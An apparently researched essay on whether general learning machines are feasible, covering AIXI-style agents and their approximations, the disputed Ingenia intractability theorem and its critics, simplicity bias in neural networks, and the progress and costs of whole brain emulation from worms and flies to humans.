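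In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, each of which uses a limited number of recent bits. Context tree weighting efficiently averages over the whole family without running each predictor separately. They also replaced exact planning with a search that samples possible futures. The agent learned simple games from experience without being given the rules. These included a three-card poker game, a search for a goal on a four-by-four grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. According to Kim and Lee, the agent can reach optimal play on such tasks with enough computation.

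Kim and Lee used these three games to test a different agent, AIQI. AIXI and the earlier agents with comparable proofs predict how the environment will respond and plan from those predictions. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead "model-free", meaning the program learns directly which actions lead to reward. AIQI is the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in such general environments. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes chooses at random. In eight runs on each game, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. However, to keep the tests manageable, Kim and Lee shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's runs and, on the grid, reduced the number of futures it sampled. The games are also tiny, so the experiments provide little evidence about general learning, and the proof is the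 more important result.

The proof shows that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible performance in every environment of a given class. Random exploration gives it this guarantee, which AIXI lacks. The proof puts no limit on how long AIQI may take to reach this level. It also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct description of its own future rewards, which depend on how it will behave. The known way to meet this condition uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

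AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from another agent's experience. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a game gives the most reward to a player who makes the same move throughout. The agent AIQI learns from chose its opening move at random, and when it opened with that move, it usually switched before the end. AIQI therefore learns that this opening led to little reward and avoids it. AIXI would instead use its model of the game to work out how much reward a better player could have received.

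### Training a network to approximate the ideal predictor

Training one neural network on many different sources provides a more direct connection to present systems. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the symbol that appears. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for a probability of one eighth. If each sequence comes from a source chosen at random, the network minimises its average penalty by acting as a Bayesian learner, which estimates how probable each source is from the symbols so far and combines the sources' predictions accordingly. Training can therefore produce a network that learns new patterns while its weights stay fixed, because the sequence serves as its memory.

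Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They trained several kinds of network on 64 million sequences. They also proved that networks trained this way would converge on Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs were lifted, given unlimited data, unlimited network capacity and perfect training.

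In the experiments, larger networks generally predicted better. The largest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched the best possible predictions on simpler data, where the researchers could calculate them. Training on random programs also slightly improved accuracy on 15 unfamiliar algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers failed when the sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024, an increase that a universal predictor would handle easily. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. They add that random programs seldom resemble human tasks, whereas language models learn from books, code and conversations that people wrote.

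Because real training is imperfect, a network only approximates the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds depends on whether performance is averaged over environments or measured in each one. Suppose a network's expected total penalty over a whole sequence exceeds the minimum by η bits. Its extra squared error, averaged over environments with the training weights, is then at most about 0.69η. In a single environment with weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w, which is very large when w is tiny.

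The proof shows how this can happen. An opening sequence might have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, and a network might predict perfectly except that it guesses at random for the 10,000 symbols after that opening. The flaw adds at most 0.01 bits to the average penalty, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to correct it. But in an environment that always begins this way, all 10,000 predictions are useless. An agent that works alone for weeks has many chances to reach a situation that was rare in training, so good average performance is weaker evidence for autonomy than for general skill.

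Developers can reduce the problem by training more on important rare tasks. In an October 2026 preprint, Li and Teng show that if developers devote 1% of training to a family of such tasks, the limit on its average extra error depends on that 1% rather than on how rare the family was before. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

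Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing the training of a large model on internet text as a limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding planning and decision-making to the trained predictor. They leave open how far the software that turns language models into agents already does this, and how far models learn to plan through reinforcement learning. They think the theory supports the conjecture that current methods could advance AI a long way, possibly beyond the human level, but that the argument is incomplete and inconclusive. They note that today's models are still weak at continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning, and that universal AI theory has not been the main source of recent progress. Approximations that improve with more computation exist, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts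 of it for steady gains.

### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. A task that needs ten bits on one universal computer may need thousands on another. The usual defence is that any universal computer can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines changes the complexity of every source by at most c. For a predictor, this raises Solomonoff's limit on total error by at most about 0.69c. That increase is negligible over an endless sequence but may matter a great deal over a human lifetime.

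Agents face a more serious problem because a belief can stop them from gathering the evidence that would correct it. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly. Given a pointless habit, such as always pressing the left button, they showed how to construct a machine on which a very short program describes a world where any other action ends reward forever. AIXI then gives that world a very high initial probability. As long as the habit earns some reward, AIXI never risks another action, so it never discovers that the threat was false. The Legg-Hutter measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, so an agent that scores highest with one machine can score very poorly with another.

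Supporters can reply that designers need not choose such a perverse machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities of the random programs has the same effect as changing the reference machine. Under mild conditions the prior remains universal, so designers can favour useful programs. In their experiments, a better way of sampling programs made interesting ones 137 times as common. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train on as much data as possible from sources that matter.

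Li and Teng show that a trained predictor's average guarantee also holds when the machine changes, but one of its terms grows by a factor of 4^c, where c is the length in bits of the interpreter between the two machines. A 20-bit interpreter, shorter than three typed characters, would multiply that term by about a trillion. This is a worst-case limit, and actual performance could be much better. But with a guarantee this weak, good performance depends mostly on the choice of training data. The mathematics shows that universal learners exist in principle, but it cannot identify which one would learn quickly in the real world.

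### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI or another agent exactly like it. A real agent runs on hardware that it could damage or improve, and it may deal with copies of itself. AIXI's model of the world leaves out these possibilities.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) redefines the agent so that its hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself. The agent then predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Reflective oracles make the set of hypotheses wide enough to include other agents of the same kind, so several agents can form consistent predictions about one another.

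These embedded agents behave differently from AIXI when they meet similar agents. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so their prior gives a higher probability to universes whose inhabitants resemble one another. Two identical agents might, for example, have to choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because each agent does better by defecting whatever the other chooses. But both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, so it has a reason to cooperate. AIXI could not represent this situation exactly. Philosophers dispute whether the embedded agent's reasoning is rational.

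Embedding the agent in its world makes the definition more realistic but no easier to compute. The embedded agents still begin with a universal prior and rely on an oracle that no ordinary computer can fully provide. Showing that a general learner is feasible requires separate evidence that a learner with limited data and computing time can find a good enough program.

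## Whether a human-like mind can be learned from data in feasible time

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning a human-like program from examples of human behaviour takes an astronomical amount of time and data, whatever method engineers use. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. If they are right, the schools that expect machines to learn human abilities from data are wrong about feasibility, and any of those schools' predicted dates are wrong too.

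### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n³ for an input of n bits. If no such method exists, the problem is intractable. The table compares a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

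| Input length (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 bits | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps the 2ⁿ method. With a computer a thousand times faster, the n³ method can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but the 2ⁿ method can handle inputs only about ten bits longer.

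Some of the best-known hard problems have not been proved intractable. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve tractably, and the class NP contains those for which it can tractably check a proposed solution. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check but may be hard to find. If P and NP were the same, it would be easy to solve enormous sudokus, break modern encryption and automate mathematical proofs (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would yield tractable methods for everything in NP, so calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P and NP differ.

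### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K for an algorithm A that satisfies

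Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation drawn from D, described in at most n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat guessing. It can be tiny, but it may shrink no faster than some fixed power of n, as 1/n² does.

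Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in each situation, so a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the required margin over chance is 1/n², the algorithm needs a success rate of only 1.01%. Dr. Ingenia's method has to find such an algorithm with only a similarly small probability. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made these requirements weak. They reason that if this task is intractable, building a convincing human-like system from messy real data must be even harder.

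### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. The solver knows in advance that the source is one of two kinds and has to work out which:

- With a perfectly predictable source, some efficient program of length k or less gives the right y for every x.
- With a nearly random source, no program of length k or less is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

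The extra term is tiny. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, it equals 1/2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. Telling perfect order from near-randomness can still be hard, because a short, fast program can produce output that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the program. Encryption depends on this. According to van Rooij and colleagues, a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

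They then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose some tractable method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it samples from an unknown Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the method many times and test every program it returns on fresh samples.
4. If the source is perfectly predictable, at least one program will very probably beat guessing by a measurable margin. If the source is nearly random, no program that short can do so.
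5. The method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the conclusion the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails in exponentially many situations. Building the mind in pieces would not help, they argue, because a tractable way to make and combine the pieces would also be a tractable way to make the whole. They also use the theorem to dispute companies' claims that AGI is inevitable, arguing that nobody can guarantee that a search will succeed without a feasible way to do it.

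### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

The main published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), argues that the proof is flawed because it uses D to mean two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof the learning method receives samples from whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on such a source, and then the proof would not reach its contradiction.

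The proof works only if the method must succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Under that requirement, it shows that no tractable method can learn from all of them, which computer scientists have broadly accepted since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. Learning human behaviour involves a much narrower range of distributions. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects in regular arrangements. A learner that exploits such structure can ignore most of the distributions the proof requires it to handle.

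Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The only fact about human behaviour that the proof uses is that a computer can sample it efficiently. Replacing "human-like AI" with "classifying ImageNet photographs" throughout would therefore prove that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012.

A defender could answer that intractability concerns how the required computation grows with input size, so success with photographs of one size proves little. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. A program can easily learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, and the task stays easy as images get larger. Yet the same substitution would "prove" that this task is intractable.

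The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst case is hard. Guerzhoy compares it to the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can meet every condition on a list. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a quick method exists when each condition involves only two of the values. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. In the same way, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that the distribution of human behaviour is itself hard to learn. Their generous assumptions about perfect data don't make up for this, because they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in some ways but harder in another.

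One possible way to repair the theorem relies on people's ability to follow algorithms with pen and paper. If they can follow any algorithm, human behaviour might include some functions that are intractable to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. Data that includes people's written working may be much easier to learn from than the answers alone, and programmers have probably already written code for the complicated procedures that people actually follow. Some human outputs are unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, but other people can't predict those either. Repairing the theorem would require identifying a part of human behaviour that is both intractable to learn and important to having a human-like mind.

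Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like behaviour is tractable to learn. He writes that nobody has shown it has the kind of structure that would make it so, and that people may never discover a learning method suited to it. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

The theorem also defines success as doing what people might do, so a chess program that plays brilliant moves no person would consider fails the formal test. Most predictions about general learners concern how well a machine performs, so the theorem would have limited bearing on them even if someone repaired the proof.

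### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. In a preprint, they also wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably, but they changed this to "cannot realistically" in the published article. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of the article, van Rooij goes further and says that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition.

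The preprint contains a partial answer to the ImageNet example. In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and they restrict the theorem to abilities that work across every domain. But the formal definition of AI-by-Learning has no condition that separates broad abilities from narrow ones. Both are distributions over strings of bits, so the proof applies equally to both. To rule out learning a human-like mind in feasible time without also ruling out learning to classify photographs, the proof would need a new premise about what makes minds different.

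Guerzhoy returned to the dispute in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He argues that if producing human-level language users is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, because a physical process here has already produced them. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an event, though a reader can avoid both by rejecting the claim that the task is intractable. His argument bears more on van Rooij and colleagues' broad conclusion than on the theorem, because evolution did not infer a program from samples of human behaviour.

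### Why no learner is best at everything

In Guerzhoy's reply, a general learner still depends on structure in its data. This dependence is unavoidable because, if every possible problem counts equally, all learners perform equally well on cases they have not seen. This result comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, whose best-known versions David Wolpert proved in the 1990s.

For example, three bits can form eight inputs, and 2⁸ = 256 functions can label each input 0 or 1. Suppose all these functions are equally likely, and a learner has seen six of the inputs, all labelled 0. Four functions fit this evidence, one for each way of labelling the remaining two inputs. Two of them label the next unseen input 0 and two label it 1, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time on average, as will one that expects it to break. More training data would not help, since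 every combination of labels for the unseen inputs would remain equally likely.

To do better than guessing, a learner must favour some of the functions that fit its data over others. This preference is called its inductive bias, and it helps only if the functions found in the world tend to be of the favoured kind. The universal prior, for example, favours short programs, and brains start with some structure from evolution. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, which means they applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. This design suits photographs because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. It would not help with images whose pixels had been randomly shuffled.

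The theorems average over a collection of problems made up almost entirely of random noise, and the actual world is far more regular. They therefore rule out a learner that is general across all logically possible tasks, but not one that is general across the tasks people face. Guerzhoy, citing David Hume, treats the success of learning from experience as a contingent fact about the universe. Any argument that machines can or cannot learn human abilities has to use evidence about the universe.

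In its account of a talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reports that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An inductive bias amounts to such an assumption, so this description of the theorem is consistent with the point above.

### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data perfectly but fail on everything else. Training usually finds a function that works on new cases, so something must bias it toward such functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks are biased toward simple functions before any training.

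Researchers studied functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights of neural networks at random many times, without training, and recorded which function each network computed. They judged a function simple if a compression method could greatly shorten its list of outputs. Simple functions turned up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely.

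The researchers then weakened this preference by increasing the spread of the random weights, which makes a network's output change erratically when its input changes slightly. Networks with the ordinary preference learned simple functions well from part of the data, while those with the weakened preference could still fit the examples they saw but did much worse on the rest. Mingard and colleagues also used Bayesian updating to combine the initial preference with each function's fit to the data, and accurately predicted which functions ordinary training would find.

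The strength of the preference for simplicity matters because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, a mild preference would still leave nearly all the probability on complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the preference also grows exponentially with complexity, so it can cancel the growth in the number of functions.

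This is good evidence that neural networks are not the neutral learners of the no-free-lunch theorems, and it helps explain why they succeed on regular data. But the experiment used tiny functions whose complexity the researchers could measure, and nobody can yet measure the complexity of human behaviour in the same way. The preference for simplicity is also a handicap when the truth is complicated. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, because grass is the simpler clue.

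A function computed by a short program can still be hard to learn. An encryption program may be short, but its output looks random, so a network's preference for visible regularity doesn't help it find the key. The perfectly predictable sources in Perfect-vs-Chance can be of this kind, which is why a preference for simple functions does not refute Hirahara's result. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that, in practice, AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped would follow if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. Intractability would defeat the learning schools only if some essential part of human thought were hidden from learners the way a cipher's key is, and no one has yet identified such a part.

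## Copying a brain in software

Engineers might be able to create a program with human abilities by copying a human brain instead of training the program on examples. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how researchers could scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. The copy would have the person's ability to learn new skills and work alone for years, and it would be autonomous in Kant's sense if people are.

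The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern computer run games written for an old console by reproducing what the console's chips do. The emulator's programmer doesn't have to understand the games. Similarly, someone emulating a brain would need a list of its parts and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but wouldn't need a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers would still need enough neuroscience to know which details matter and whether the copy works. The argument also assumes that brains are computable, that a scan can capture everything relevant, and that a computer can run the result.

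### Why the copy has to come from inside the brain

Watching what a system does may reveal very little about its program. In 1950 Turing described a small program, using 1,000 units of storage, that he had written for the Manchester computer. It took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. He was answering the claim that people cannot be machines because nobody can find the laws that govern their behaviour. If observers could fail to find the laws of so small a program, their failure to find the laws of human behaviour does not prove that people are not machines.

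Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

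This is a good reason to scan the brain when the aim is to copy a particular person. It is a weaker argument against training a machine to be generally capable, because many different programs could do a job well and the trainer needs only one of them.

### From tissue to a running model

The scan destroys the brain, because technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People check the tracing and correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. To turn the map into a model, researchers must also give every neuron and synapse numbers that determine how it responds. A computer then updates all the neurons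 and synapses many times a second, while a simulated body in simulated surroundings provides sensory input and carries out movements.

How much detail the model needs depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a cut-off below which finer detail can be ignored. A computer's logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire, so an emulator can ignore the currents and track only 0s and 1s. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain has a cut-off at the level of cells or synapses, nobody needs to record the starting state of 10^26 particles, as Landgrebe and Smith claim they would. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no cut-off.

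They estimated what a human emulation running at normal speed would require at different levels of detail:

| What the model tracks | Values or connections | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 50 | 10^15 |
| The firing of each neuron | 10^15 | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each small compartment of a neuron | 10^16 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
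| The same, plus the chemicals in each compartment | 10^18 | 1 million | 10^25 |
| Every molecule | 10^25 | 310 trillion | 10^43 |

The electrical model, for example, has 10^15 compartments. Each needs about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected the necessary level of detail to lie between modeling the firing of each neuron and modeling the chemicals in each compartment. Modeling the chemicals takes ten million times as much computing power as modeling the firing.

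This makes the projected dates uncertain too. For the electrical model, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a million-dollar computer would be fast enough in 2033 if supercomputer prices kept falling as they had, but only in 2068 if prices followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. A billion-dollar computer would be fast enough 11 years earlier on the first trend and 19 years earlier on the second. The calculation covers only the hardware, and copying a brain would also require a model to run on it.

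### Forty years with the worm's map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system showing about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerves to muscles and 600 electrical junctions. They assembled the map from slices of five worms. Nobody has yet turned it into a full emulation of the worm's nervous system.

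The closest attempts reproduce some of the worm's movements. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, which sends information back to the simulated brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this worm follows a chemical signal with a realistic zigzag, and removing its synapses impairs its forward movement. But the map did not include connection strengths, so the developers adjusted them until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the model works as a worm does.

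In another experiment, researchers used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The map omits this signaling.

Defenders of emulation can point out that the worm is an awkward test. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, that are common in other brains, and its flexible, moving body makes them hard to record. Researchers could not activate particular worm neurons with light until 2005. These difficulties explain much of the delay, but defenders who cite them are also accepting that a complete map is only a first step.

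### The fruit fly

The adult fruit fly has shown that wiring alone can explain more than the worm's history suggests. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The project took 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model with about 127,400 neurons, all following the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is proportional to

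W · s · n

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is one constant for the whole brain. Shiu's team adjusted only W. They set it so that a strong signal from the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The team then used the model to make predictions about feeding and antenna grooming, such as which neurons would respond to a taste and which were necessary for a movement. They compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct, which is impressive for a model with one adjusted number. However, these behaviors are short, largely fixed responses, and the simulated brain is inactive until someone stimulates it.

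Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used training to fill in what the wiring map omits. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system with the real pattern of connections, then adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. The network was not fitted to recordings of neurons, yet it reproduced known features of the fly's motion-detecting cells, including the directions they prefer. The results got worse when the researchers disrupted the wiring or swapped excitatory and inhibitory synapses, so the model's success depended on the map.

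The startup Eon Systems has since connected a version of Shiu's model to a simulated fly body that walks, grooms and drinks. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports the company's claim that this is the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. But the scan did not include the nerves that control the fly's muscles. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the system links brain signals to the body model's own movement patterns. Cuarto Poder also says the simulated behaviour is 91% accurate, although that figure comes from Shiu's earlier predictions. Eon had not released the new part of the work, the connection between brain and body, for others to check when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared.

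A newer map, published in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026, includes the missing nerves. It covers about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that the map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. Two days after the map was published, a graduate student showed a simulated fly, which he had built from it with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, flying in the video game Minecraft.

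Similar demonstrations followed, including a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined those whose source he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on a single song and could not play others. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which could produce most of the behavior without the connectome's help. Mineault considers a complete loop through an intact connectome still a research problem.

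### Mouse cortex and the cost of larger maps

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected, though people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Before preserving the brain, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons over almost 20 hours, so scientists can compare wiring and activity in the same animal. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the brain, and only 104 of its neurons have been fully proofread.

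Mapping larger brains would be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 100 billion would cost $10 trillion. A 2023 estimate for the mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, is in the same range. It put imaging the whole brain at $200–300 million and human proofreading at another $7–21 billion, as Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

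Proofreading accounts for most of that cost, so better software could reduce it quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues write that recent AI methods cut the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammal brain to about the cost of imaging it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around half a billion dollars. A human brain would still be far harder to map. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, its images would take up more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

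### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and at how many points. It does not directly show how strongly or quickly each synapse acts, or how readily each neuron fires. Shiu's model instead treats all synapses as equally strong, which may work because flies' brains are very alike. Mineault notes that wiring largely determines function in a fly, whereas learning shapes much of the function of a mammal's cortex. If a person's knowledge depends on small differences between synapses, a model that gave every synapse the same strength would lose that knowledge.

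Chemical signals are missing too. Neuromodulators change how whole groups of neurons respond, and some act for hours. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of signalling molecules and receptors in the worm alone, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included these molecules. Newer methods that swell the tissue before imaging can label particular proteins, so later maps may recover some of this information.

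A brain map captures a single moment, so it may preserve the effects of past learning without revealing the rules by which synapses change. This is the most serious gap for a prediction about learners. A human emulation without those rules might recognise its family but would form no lasting memories, so it could not learn a new skill or manage a long project. Losing the person's memories would matter less, because an emulation that kept a human capacity to learn would still be a general learner and could be educated again.

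Recording living brains could supply the missing numbers, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual neurons and spikes. Physical limits may prevent this in mammals for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose measuring everything in worms, fish and flies, learning how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and applying the same inference to mammals. Whether human emulation is feasible may depend on how well that inference transfers. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a direct test in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation shows the trained response.

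### Faster and more numerous than people

A working emulation could surpass people without any improvement to its design. Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, has studied the economic consequences since his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. A firm could train one emulated engineer and then make as many copies as it could afford hardware for. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines that typical emulations run about a thousand times faster than people, so a year of thought would take less than nine hours. Tens of thousands of emulated experts could then do ten years of work in under four days. If they coordinated well, they might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, though no copy would understand anything the original person could not have understood with enough time.

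According to Cuarto Poder, Eon's Michael Andregg expects digital minds to think much faster than biological ones because transistors are billions of times faster than neurons. That comparison greatly overstates the likely gain, since a computer performs many operations to reproduce each event in a neuron. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a computer would need 10^21 FLOP/s to run even the model of firing neurons a thousand times faster than a living brain. Its processors would also have to exchange signals a thousand times faster, and communication and memory are already the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one leading chip does arithmetic fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain, but the chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one or two terabytes.

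### Before or after other AI

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had a clearer path than other approaches to AI, because researchers could measure how far they still had to go, though they listed AI among the technologies that might overtake it. Hanson expected emulations to arrive first, within about a century. The AI researchers he asked typically estimated that their subfields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and at that rate the rest would take centuries. Language models have since advanced much faster than that.

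Forecasts are more cautious about emulating humans than small animals. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Eon has a more ambitious plan to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

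Better AI would shorten that wait, since software already does most of the tracing and AI models help write the simulations. But an AI that could remove the remaining obstacles on its own would have to do years of original neuroscience, and by then a general learner would already exist without anyone having copied a brain.

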